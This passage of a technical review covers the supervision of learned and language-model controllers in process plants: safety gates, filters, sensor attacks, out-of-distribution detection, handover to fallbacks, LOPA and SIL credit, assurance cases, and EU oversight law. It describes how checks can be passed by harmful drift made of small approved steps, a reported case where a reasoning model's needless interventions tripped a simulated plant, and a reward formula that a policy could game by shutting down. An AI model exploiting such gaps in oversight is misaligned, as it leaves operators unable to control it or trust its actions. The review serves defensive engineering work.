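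Rosenthal also reports that the gate corrected 318 harmful proposals. This is compatible with the figure of 534, because the two counts come from sorting the same 590 blocks in different ways.

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Corrected a harmful proposal | 318 |
| Replaced the original target with itself, so nothing changed | 221 |
| Ended the run | 51 |
| Total | 590 |

The limit that coincided with the target caused 534 blocks, and everything else caused 56. Even if all 56 corrected harmful proposals, the badly placed limit made the other 262 of the 318 corrections. "Harmful" here means that the proposal would have taken the column off its target, which is much less serious than causing an accident.

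So the gate's decisions were often right for the wrong reason. In the affected runs at the normal operating point, it blocked 11 of every 12 proposals, and control got no worse because the original target was at least as good as the language model's proposals. After a 20% drop in feed, for instance, the median error fell from 0.198 to 0.061. Operators who counted each block as a danger averted would greatly overestimate the gate's safety benefit. Rosenthal mainly recommends setting the operating target slightly inside the safety limit.

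All of this took place in simulation, where the gate's copy of the column used the same equations as the column and lacked only information about future feed changes. On a real column, the copy would be less accurate and the purity measurements would be noisy, so a gate this strict would probably block more good proposals and miss some bad ones.

### When the readings or the list of hazards are wrong

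A barrier filter with a perfect model can still fail if a sensor sticks. If the tank's level sensor sticks when the margin is 10 points, the filter will allow a rise of 2 points at every step, and the tank will reach its limit after five steps. A separate safety system with its own sensor may still trip the plant. Software can also check whether the level agrees with the measured inflow and outflow, if that check has been included.

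Deliberate manipulation is worse, because an attacker can make false readings agree with one another. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks that leave several possible states consistent with the data. The filter it describes works out all of these states and chooses an action that is safe in every one. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) replaces part of that calculation with a bound that is quicker to compute. In tests described in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a filter kept a drone out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

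This approach needs an action that is safe in every possible state. If one reading shows a tank near its upper limit and another shows it near its lower limit, draining and filling may both be unsafe. An operator can send someone to check the tank.

Hazards that nobody listed are the hardest to deal with, because the filter gives no sign that its list is incomplete. The list might cover temperature, pressure and purity but not the slow corrosion that a new combination of settings causes. A policy rewarded for saving steam may also be more likely than an operator to find such a combination, since it tries whatever the list permits. Human approvers may miss the corrosion too, but they have a clearer advantage with temporary hazards, such as those present while a crew is working on the condenser.

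The filter's intervention can also be a hazard. Hobbs and colleagues list conditions under which the F-16 system must not act, including aerial refuelling and landing. A plant needs a similar list. For example, a fallback that opens a drain valve should not do so while somebody is working on the drain.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can add software that detects when the plant's conditions differ from those the policy was trained in. The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests such detectors on sensor malfunctions, changing disturbances and slow shifts in the environment.

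A common measure of unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

where z is the current set of readings, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how closely they move together. Suppose two neighbouring tray temperatures each vary by about 1 °C and have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 °C above average, d is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If one is 1.5 °C above and the other 1.5 °C below, d is about 6.7, although each reading is normal by itself. This could reveal the faulty thermometer that an operator would spot by comparing trays.

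Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, used the Mahalanobis distance on a particle accelerator problem. A neural network compressed each beam profile into a few numbers, and software measured their distance from the training data. If it was too large, control passed from the learned policy to extremum seeking, which needs no model and improves its settings by making small test moves. The detector identified the unfamiliar profiles that appeared when magnets moved.

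Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept before the policy hands over control. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which deals with a local power network, sets this threshold using cases that were kept out of training and on which the policy performed badly. If there are 200 such cases and the engineers accept missing 5%, they choose the threshold that would have handed 190 of them to a conventional optimiser. The 5% applies only to cases like those 200, so it is a poor guide to other kinds of failure.

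False alarms also limit how sensitive a detector can be. With 288 proposals a day, a 1% false-alarm rate interrupts the column's controller about three times a day. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or lead operators to disregard alerts, while missed detections may let hazardous operation continue. The paper's own, more elaborate detection signal showed no advantage in testing.

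### Handing over control

A detector or filter is useful only if something better can take over. The usual fallback is PID loops with fixed setpoints, which may work only near the conditions engineers tuned them for. The loops in Rosenthal's study were tuned for the normal feed rate and could not be expected to cope with rates 20% higher or lower. A plant that switched to them because of an unusual feed would be using them in the conditions they handle worst. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex design that has several fallbacks and checks each proposed action against all of them.

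Some monitors detect a bad action only after it has taken effect. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) gives a condition for this case, intended for heavy robots. In the tank example, if each period of learned control can raise the level by up to 2 points before the monitor reacts, each recovery has to lower it by more than 2. Otherwise, repeated switching may never return the tank to its intended level.

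The switch itself can upset the process. Suppose the policy has the steam valve 62% open and the idle PID loop calculates 48%. An immediate switch would close the valve by 14 percentage points. Engineers normally avoid this by making the idle loop track the valve's actual position, so that it starts from 62% and moves from there. Google made its return to local cooling rules gradual for a similar reason. But if the valve closes at 2 points a minute, the change takes seven minutes, which may be too long for a plant close to a limit.

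If the same threshold governs both directions, control can also pass back and forth repeatedly, which wears out valves. To prevent this, the fallback can take over when the tank's margin falls to 2 points and return control only when the margin is back above 5. Hobbs and colleagues also describe systems that keep the fallback in charge until a person has assessed the problem. That seems better after a suspected sensor fault, because an automatic return would depend on the readings in doubt. The plant could then run in approval mode until the operator understood what had happened.

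### Reasoning models in abnormal situations

A fixed fallback cannot identify what has gone wrong. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could. Without special training for the task, the models supervised the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They could change setpoints within limits, switch on protective functions that engineers had prepared, run approved procedures, order a shutdown, or do nothing, but they could not move valves directly.

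Software checked every action against fixed limits. For most actions, it also simulated the next six hours and blocked any that looked likely to trip the plant or that left a small margin smaller than doing nothing would.

The 39 test runs covered 13 situations. The plant tripped in 15 runs under the basic control loops alone, and in none with Claude Sonnet 5 at its high reasoning setting. The model identified the cause at some point in all 15 runs where the plant would otherwise have tripped. A plant that fell back only on the basic loops would therefore have lost production in situations that a better supervisor could handle.

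Alhazmi then removed the checks, first the simulation and then all of them, and the plant still stayed within its limits in all 39 runs. The result therefore came from the model's decisions and the restricted set of actions. This is weak evidence that a plant could do without the checks, because a model that failed in 2% of such situations would still complete 39 runs without a failure nearly half the time.

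The plant tripped in 3 of 156 runs across four configurations using three models, and the checks had approved the actions that led to these trips. In one run, the model intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its successive changes, each acceptable by itself, drained a vessel until the plant tripped. Rosenthal's gate similarly accepted a harmful drift one small step at a time. A limit on the total change over an hour or a shift might catch some of these sequences, but it would also restrict legitimate changes. The simulation could also wrongly predict that an action was safe, because it did not include the actual disturbance.

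Simpler methods did nearly as well. Conventional control with the prepared protective functions switched on also avoided every trip, as did a simple table of rules, although the table named the right cause in only 2 of the 15 runs. Alhazmi did not compare these results with the performance of human operators. Diagnosis would probably matter most in a situation for which nobody had prepared a protective function, but the tests did not include such a situation.

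### A fair comparison with an approver

The simulator trial outlined earlier for experienced operators could also show whether a filter does better than an approver. The simulated plant would have to differ from the filter's model, and engineers should finish the filter before they see the test cases. Besides faulty sensors and maintenance work, these should include slow drifts made of small steps and states from which the fallback cannot recover. Suppose the test contains 100 bad proposals, with these results:

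| | Approver rejects | Approver accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 55 | 25 |
| Filter passes | 15 | 5 |

The filter stops 80 bad proposals and the approver stops 70. They disagree on 40, of which the filter stops 25 and the approver stops 15. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. With 400 bad proposals and the same proportions, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

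The filter also has to let good proposals through. It could stop all 100 bad ones by blocking everything, so researchers should record how many good proposals each side blocks. They should also record what the plant does after a block, because a bad handover after a correct rejection can still end in a trip. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses comparable measures for software that decides whether a whole policy is fit to run, including the false-go rate, which is how often the software approves a policy it should have refused.

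The 15 proposals that only the approver stopped need individual review. If they would merely have wasted some steam, the filter could replace the approver. If several involved a crew working on the condenser, engineers could give the filter a record of isolated equipment and repeat the test with new cases.

A plant that starts in approval mode can collect similar evidence on its own process. The filter runs in the background, and the software records whether it would block each proposal before the operator responds. The case for ending approval would be strong if these records covered several feed changes and a maintenance period, and showed that the filter would have blocked every proposal operators were right to reject.

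## What evidence each arrangement needs before it runs

Before a learned controller acts on a plant, the plant's owner has to judge whether the policy, the people, the filter and the safety system are safe enough together. Process-safety engineers already judge ordinary equipment this way. They assume that any part can fail and estimate how often several parts would fail together and hurt somebody.

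### Protection layers and integrity levels

IEC 61511 is based on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers list the ways the plant could harm people and estimate how often each would happen if nothing intervened. The company decides how often it can tolerate each one. The ratio of the two frequencies is the required risk reduction, which separate layers of protection must provide.

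The usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Two of its originators are among the authors of a recent review, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, who think engineers have probably carried out several million such analyses. The calculation is one multiplication:

frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Each PFD is a layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it.

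Suppose too much steam could burst the distillation column, and the company will tolerate that once in 10,000 years. Once in ten years, the control system fails and supplies too much steam. The operator fails to respond correctly to the high-pressure alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve also fails one time in ten. The column would then burst once in 1,000 years, so the SIS has to reduce the risk by another factor of ten.

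A single relief valve fails only about once in 100 demands, but plants often have isolation valves next to it, and Bridges and colleagues report site studies in which people had left these closed by mistake 1 to 4% of the time. An industry guideline therefore credits the relief valve with reducing risk by only a factor of ten until a site has audited its own error rate or installed something more reliable.

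Engineers grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
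| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The column's trip must reduce risk by a factor of ten, the minimum for SIL 1. The figures are less exact than they look, because a typical input to the calculation could be ten times too high or too low. Bridges and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where the calculated risk of a core meltdown in licensing studies is one in a million per reactor per year. By their count, the world's reactors have had five publicly reported meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,800 reactor-years. They regard any calculated risk below one in 10,000 years as meaningless.

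### Why control and operators earn a factor of ten

An ordinary control loop can also prevent an accident, for example by opening a vent as the pressure rises. IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction a plant can claim for such a loop to a factor of ten, as Kenexis explains. A larger claim would put the loop in the safety integrity level (SIL) range, and the plant would have to design, test and maintain it as a safety function. Few plants treat control software that way, because engineers retune it and operators switch loops to manual whenever they need to.

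The standard also limits the control system to two roles in any one accident scenario, and causing the accident counts as one of them. The two roles must be independent of each other. Adding a second controller on hot standby does not make them independent, and neither would running a second copy of the same policy, since both copies would make the same mistake.

There is less agreement on how much credit to give an operator's response to an alarm. Some practitioners give none and others claim a factor above ten, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*. The usual compromise is a factor of ten, with conditions. Course material from Purdue University requires an audible or visible alarm (a reading on a screen is not enough), somebody always present to notice it, and training in a written response. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with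 have no programme for testing how operators respond to critical alarms.

### When the policy is the cause

The calculation should count a policy that can set too much steam among the initiating causes, along with stuck valves and failed sensors. The policy can also fail in ways that a single loop can't, such as raising the steam and cutting the reflux at the same moment, or holding the column at the edge of its limits for days because its reward favours that. A policy that writes 20 setpoints can get them all wrong at once, but hazard studies usually consider one failed loop at a time.

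The figure of one control failure in ten years comes from the industry's long experience with ordinary loops. Nobody has comparable experience with a new policy. If the company could justify only an assumption of one failure a year, the column's trip would need a risk reduction factor of 100.

Human approval does little to lower that requirement, because LOPA's independence rule lets engineers count the operators on a shift only once in a scenario. If one of them approved the setpoint that raised the pressure, engineers can't credit the same shift again for responding to the alarm.

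| | Approval mode | Supervised autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy picks a dangerous setpoint | Once a year | Once a year |
| Approver misses it | 1 in 10 | Does not apply |
| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | No credit | 1 in 10 |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Factor the trip must supply | 100 | 100 |

To count as a layer, the approver must also cut the risk at least tenfold, which means catching at least 90% of bad proposals. An approver who catches 70% cuts the risk by a factor of only 3.3 and does not count. To show a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a plant would need the approver to catch all of 29 planted errors, or all but one of 46. Approval may still be worth having to protect product quality and reduce equipment wear, which this calculation leaves out.

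### Why the SIS needs its own sensors and software

Suppose the trip fails one time in 100 on its own but shares a pressure sensor with the policy, and failures of that sensor cause 5% of the dangerous rises in pressure. The trip will miss all of those, so its overall chance of failing rises to about 6% and its risk reduction factor falls from 100 to about 17.

If the policy and the safety trip run on one controller, or engineers load both from one workstation, a single bad update or intruder can compromise both. The trip also shouldn't rely on a value estimated by a learned model, such as a concentration inferred from temperatures, because the model may be wrong in the same conditions as the policy.

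A safety filter usually fails this test of independence, because it reads the policy's sensors and often runs on the policy's computer. Engineers can use it to argue that the policy will cause fewer demands on the SIS, but they should not also count it as a separate layer. When they estimate how often the filter fails, they also have to include the time it is switched off. A filter that fails once in 1,000 demands when active but spends 2% of the year in bypass fails about once in 48 demands overall. Bridges and colleagues similarly criticise the SIS standards because the SIL calculation covers only the instruments. It omits errors such as leaving a function in bypass, which can make an installed SIL 3 function perform like SIL 1.

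### What operating hours prove

A plant could try to show from experience that its policy rarely fails. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is exp(−λn). The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

| Record without a failure | Hours | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 35-day run at Yokkaichi | 840 | 3.6 per 1,000 hours, or once in 12 days |
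| Four calendar years | About 35,000 | 8.6 per 100,000 hours, or once in 16 months |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours, or once in 11 years |

The true rate may be far lower in each case, but the record alone can't show that. The 35-day run gave good evidence that the controller could operate the column, but almost none about rare failures.

The last row matters because IEC 61511 doesn't let engineers assume a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for a control system that wasn't built to the standard. That rate is easy to support for ordinary PID loops, because a thousand similar loops accumulate 300,000 hours in under two weeks and plants have run them for decades. A policy trained for one column has only its own operating hours, and a single failure would raise the total needed to support the same claim to about 54 years.

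The practical answer is to claim less reliability for the controller. Three years without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure a year, and the plant can then specify a trip that is adequate for that rate. The four years at Yokkaichi would just about be enough if the controller ran continuously and unchanged, but there may have been more than one version.

The hours must also include the conditions in which the policy might fail. If the policy is dangerous only during upsets and the column has five a year, four years provide 20 tests. Twenty successes leave open a failure rate of up to 14% per upset. A fast simulator could produce 300,000 hours in days, but simulated hours provide little evidence about faults that the simulator leaves out.

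Engineers also need to count it as a failure of the policy when the filter blocks a dangerous setpoint or an operator switches the policy off just in time. Bridges and colleagues find that plant staff often leave out faults that somebody corrected before they caused trouble. A log that records only accidents measures how well the whole plant copes with the policy's mistakes.

### Standards for AI near a safety function

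The record is always too short at first, so the plant needs evidence about how engineers built and tested the policy. The main reference is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report (TR 5469) that the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted without changes. It offers information and examples, so a plant can't certify a controller against it. Its classification is still useful because it sorts AI systems by how close they come to the safety function.

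| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety function, either deciding or only diagnosing | No |
| B | Helps engineers develop a safety function, then stays out of it | No |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Sits outside it and cannot affect it | Possible |

A second scale classifies the technology. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards, and Class II can meet them in part, with extra methods to fill the gaps. Nobody yet knows a sufficient method for Class III. TR 5469 places deep learning models mostly in Classes II and III. A Class III component has no accepted route to approval at levels A to C, but any class is acceptable at level D.

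This gives a supplier a strong reason to claim level D. TR 5469's example of level D is software isolation, which keeps a faulty AI program from corrupting the safety program. But a controller can also affect the SIS through the process, because a bad setpoint can raise the pressure until the trip has to operate. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. Most policies that write setpoints or move valves therefore seem to belong at level C, where learning has to stop before the policy goes into service.

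Level B covers AI that helps to design a safety function, for instance by choosing a trip point. Using DRL to tune an ordinary PID loop falls outside it, although bad tuning can cause more trips.

TR 5469 cautions that a person who approves or overrides an AI system may not reduce the risk enough, and may even add to it. In its example, a driver who doesn't know about black ice on the road can't see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

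ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the TS 22440 series. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI. Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period for its committee draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026, and committee drafts normally go through further votes.

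The series may also affect controllers that claim no SIL. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, an October 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, discusses AI that provides less risk reduction than SIL 1. The writer worries about developers who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Some people would regulate this kind of AI lightly, but the writer says the working group is moving towards asking for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works. A careful plant could meet these modest demands now.

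### Assurance cases for a learned policy

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts that process for reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL.

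AMLAS-RL has six stages:

1. Set the safety requirements that the policy has to meet, based on a hazard study of the whole system.
2. Translate them into terms that the developers can use.
3. Write plans for training, internal tests and verification.
4. Train the policy and test it internally.
5. Have a separate team verify it.
6. Test it within the full system, and log its errors.

The third stage differs most from the original method, in which engineers prepare a dataset. A policy usually generates its own data in a simulator, so the developers must show that the simulator is accurate, covers the operating conditions, and supplies the same kind of readings as the real equipment. The verification team writes its own plan, which the developers can't see until they have finished, so they can't train a policy, even by accident, to pass the final tests.

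Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated delivery vehicle, which must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
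| Verifiers, 250 starts close to an obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The policy passed both sets of random trials but failed two of the three requirements when it started near an obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore send it back to the planning stage. A verification team for the distillation column could likewise start its tests close to flooding, with a sensor reading low or with half the condenser isolated.

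The passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57 to 63%, so the policy could easily fall short of 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the reported figure is an average of 16, which can include many missions well over 20. An assurance case makes such gaps easier to find because it puts each requirement next to its evidence, but somebody still has to check that the two match.

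### Checks on a compressed-air policy

Engineers can also examine what a policy has learned. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues did this in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (December 2025), for a policy that runs the air compressors of a tool factory. The factory has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. They recorded the system every five seconds for about two weeks, used the data to set up a simulator based on the ideal gas law, and trained the policy in it.

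To check the policy, the researchers first held the pressure constant, raised the forecast demand from zero to far more than any one compressor could supply, and plotted the policy's response. Output should rise with demand, and it did, with jumps where the policy brought in another compressor.

The second check measured sensitivity. For each input, the researchers calculated

G = average of |∂(output)/∂(input)|

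over 800 random states. Pressure had the most influence, followed by the forecast for the next five seconds. The third check used SHAP, a method that divides a decision among the inputs according to how much each one moves the output away from its usual value. Low pressure and high expected demand both pushed the output up, as they should.

SHAP and the sensitivity measure mostly agreed on how to rank the inputs, although in one configuration SHAP ranked the load on a compressor above the demand forecast and the sensitivity measure ranked it below. The researchers also applied SHAP to a policy that had barely begun training. It ranked the load on one compressor as the most important input, ahead of pressure, so SHAP can reveal at least some policies that are unfit to install.

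In a simulation of one typical day from the factory's records, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, mainly by keeping the pressure lower while staying under the 8 bar limit. The researchers never connected the policy to the compressors. They leave longer tests to later work and call for more research on rare conditions before anyone uses such a policy where safety depends on it.

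These checks are good at catching a policy that has learned something absurd. An engineer could sweep one tray temperature on the column and confirm that the policy calls for less steam as the tray gets hotter. The checks are much less likely to find a bad action that occurs only between the tested points. Part of the policy's network can also carry over information from earlier readings, and tests on single, static states may miss its effect.

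A simpler check is to read the reward formula. In the compressed-air study, the published formula penalises energy use, frequent switching and pressure above the target. It has no penalty for pressure below the target, so a policy that switched everything off would get the best possible score. The trained policy didn't do this, so the software probably had another restraint that isn't in the paper. A reviewer of a real installation should ask to see any such restraint.

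### Approval after a change

When engineers retrain a policy, much of the earlier evidence no longer applies. In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct one function without changing the others, but a neural network isn't divided into separate functions like this. TR 5469 notes that data added to reduce one risk can change how the model handles another, so a column policy retrained to cope with sudden rain might respond differently to a change of feed.

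Engineers can limit the work of checking a new version by running it and the old version on the same recorded states and concentrating on the cases where their actions differ. They should also repeat the full set of tests, including every case that an earlier version failed. The verification team needs some new cases because the developers have seen the old ones. The new version can then make proposals in the background or in approval mode before it takes control, with the old version ready to be restored.

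The count of operating hours restarts with each new version of a policy. A policy that engineers retrain every three months never accumulates more than about 2,200 hours, which is too few to support a claim that it fails less than once a month. Frequent updates may improve control, but the plant then has to rely more on tests, limits and the safety instrumented system (SIS).

Changes to the plant can invalidate the evidence even if the policy stays the same. A new sensor with a slightly different offset produces readings unlike those in the training data. Engineers call this data drift, and software that looks for unusual readings has a fair chance of detecting it. In concept drift, the readings look normal but the right response to them has changed, for instance because new trays separate the liquids better. The same software may miss this.

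A plant's change procedure should cover the policy whenever somebody changes a sensor, a valve, the tuning of a loop beneath the policy, the range of feeds, a safety limit or the number of controllers each operator reviews.

### Policies that keep learning

If the column's policy kept learning in service and updated itself after every action, it would go through 288 versions a day, none of which would have passed a test. The policy might also need to explore on the live column. TR 5469 describes such a system as moving gradually away from the behaviour that engineers verified, and allows learning in operation only at level D.

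Engineers would have to show that the column stays safe whatever the policy learns. Safety would therefore depend entirely on the filter, the limits and the SIS, which must not change as the policy learns. Engineers would also have to allow for a higher rate of demands on the SIS, since the policy can get worse. They can show that the column stays safe where the limits are narrow and every action within them is harmless, but a policy confined that tightly may have little left to learn.

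Installing separately trained versions, as ENEOS does at Yokkaichi, should provide most of the benefit without these problems.

### What to show before start-up

| Arrangement | The person | The policy | The filter | The SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | Catches at least 90% of planted errors in the time available, if the plant claims credit for approval; earns no second credit for the alarm | Passes independent tests near the limits; the share of bad proposals is known | Blocks dangerous proposals even after a person accepts them | Has its own sensors and software, and copes with the worst setpoint an operator could accept |
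| Veto window | Is present and can object before the timer runs out, including at busy times | Meets the same standard as under supervised autonomy, because silence lets every action through | Works with nobody at the screen | Copes with the worst setpoint within the limits, with no credit for the veto unless tests support it |
| Supervised autonomy | Notices a failure in drills and switches to the fallback in time | Passes independent tests, then runs in the background or in approval mode; any claimed failure rate matches the hours run by that version | Keeps the plant recoverable for any output, with known limits on model error and a tested handover | Is good enough for a demand once a year, or more often if the record is short |
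| Learning used only for tuning | An engineer checks the new values and can restore the old ones | No policy runs live; the tuned controller has an adequate stability margin | Fixed ranges for the tuning constants are usually enough | The existing assessment still holds with the new tuning |

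## Who is responsible and what the law requires

A plant can have good evidence that its controller is safe and still have an accident. Investigators, insurers and perhaps a court will then ask who was responsible. Some people want a named person to answer for every action the controller takes. Others object that an approver with little time or information would take the blame for a decision that belonged to the system's designers.

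### A name beside every action

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The people who build a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for a particular action, but the operator didn't choose the action either. If the distillation column's policy supplies far too much steam, for example, nobody involved decided that it should.

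A named approver closes this gap, because someone with the authority to refuse has agreed to the action. People probably also check an action more carefully when they have to sign for it. Plants already do this for dangerous maintenance. Before a crew opens a pipe, a named person signs a permit to confirm that the pipe is empty and isolated.

That person, though, can inspect the pipe and delay the job until satisfied. An operator with a minute to choose between 4.2 and 4.3 tonnes of steam an hour has no equivalent check.

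### Blaming the person nearest the controls

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her view, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

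In March 2018 an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had also made the software wait one second before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among drivers whose job was monitoring the car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

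That driver was clearly at fault. But an operator who approves a bad steam setpoint because a thermometer has failed may have done everything the job allowed, and the operator's name will still be in the log beside the action.

Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that accountability should rest with those who design, make and deploy a system, not with workers. In their example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, and the driver has no record that would show why.

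### Who could have prevented it

The two positions are easier to reconcile if people answer only for decisions they had a real chance to get right.

| What went wrong | Who had a real chance to prevent it |
|---|---|
| An operator accepted a large steam increase despite a sensor warning on the screen and several minutes to decide | The operator |
| An operator accepted a bad proposal while handling 200 an hour | The manager who set the workload |
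| The controller stayed within its limits, but nobody had narrowed them while a crew isolated half the condenser | Whoever set the limits or issued the work permit |
| A retrained policy went live without repeat tests | The engineer who released it |
| The supplier knew of a failure mode and kept quiet | The supplier |

A plant can therefore also name the person responsible for an autonomous action, who is whoever signed off the limits and the version of the policy in use. The operator would be responsible only for failing to step in after a clear sign of trouble.

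European law already tends not to put all the blame on the operator. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, workers have duties, but these do not reduce the employer's responsibility. A new Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026, so an injured worker can claim compensation from the maker of a defective controller without proving negligence.

### What Article 14 asks for

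The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a specific article on human oversight, Article 14, which applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Their suppliers, which the Act calls providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
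- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. The article's only approval rule is for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anybody acts on it, and its absence elsewhere seems deliberate. Supervised autonomy can therefore comply if the operator can understand the controller, step in and stop it. But oversight must also match the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting, so a provider might conclude that a particular process does need approval.

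For an unstable reactor, stopping in a safe state also requires a working fallback.

Approval mode doesn't automatically comply either, because accepting a proposal without being able to interpret it isn't oversight in the sense of Article 14. Under Article 26, the plant (the "deployer") must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operators at Yokkaichi who telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI may have been unsure of their authority.

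A plant can't avoid these duties by adding an approver. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, in the European Commission's view, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in its decisions.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management, has come out so far, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Engineers still have no official standard for adequate oversight.

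Providers and deployers of ordinary learned controllers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Production controller or safety component

An industrial controller is usually high-risk only if it is a safety component. The Omnibus defines this as a component that either fulfils a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or endangers people or property if it fails. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces two new paragraphs that apply this definition to optimisers. Under these paragraphs, an AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

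The column's policy exists to save steam and has no safety function, so whether it counts as a safety component depends on what happens when it fails. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a similar example. An AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if, given the appliance's design, the system's failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only optimises the heating schedule is not a safety component, because its failure leads to a cold house or a higher bill.

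The draft excludes purely theoretical dangers and treats the system's architecture and failure modes as the main evidence. An independent SIS therefore helps a company argue that its optimiser is not a safety component, but may not settle the question. The plant's own hazard study may list the policy as a possible cause of a burst column, which would count against any claim that the policy is harmless.

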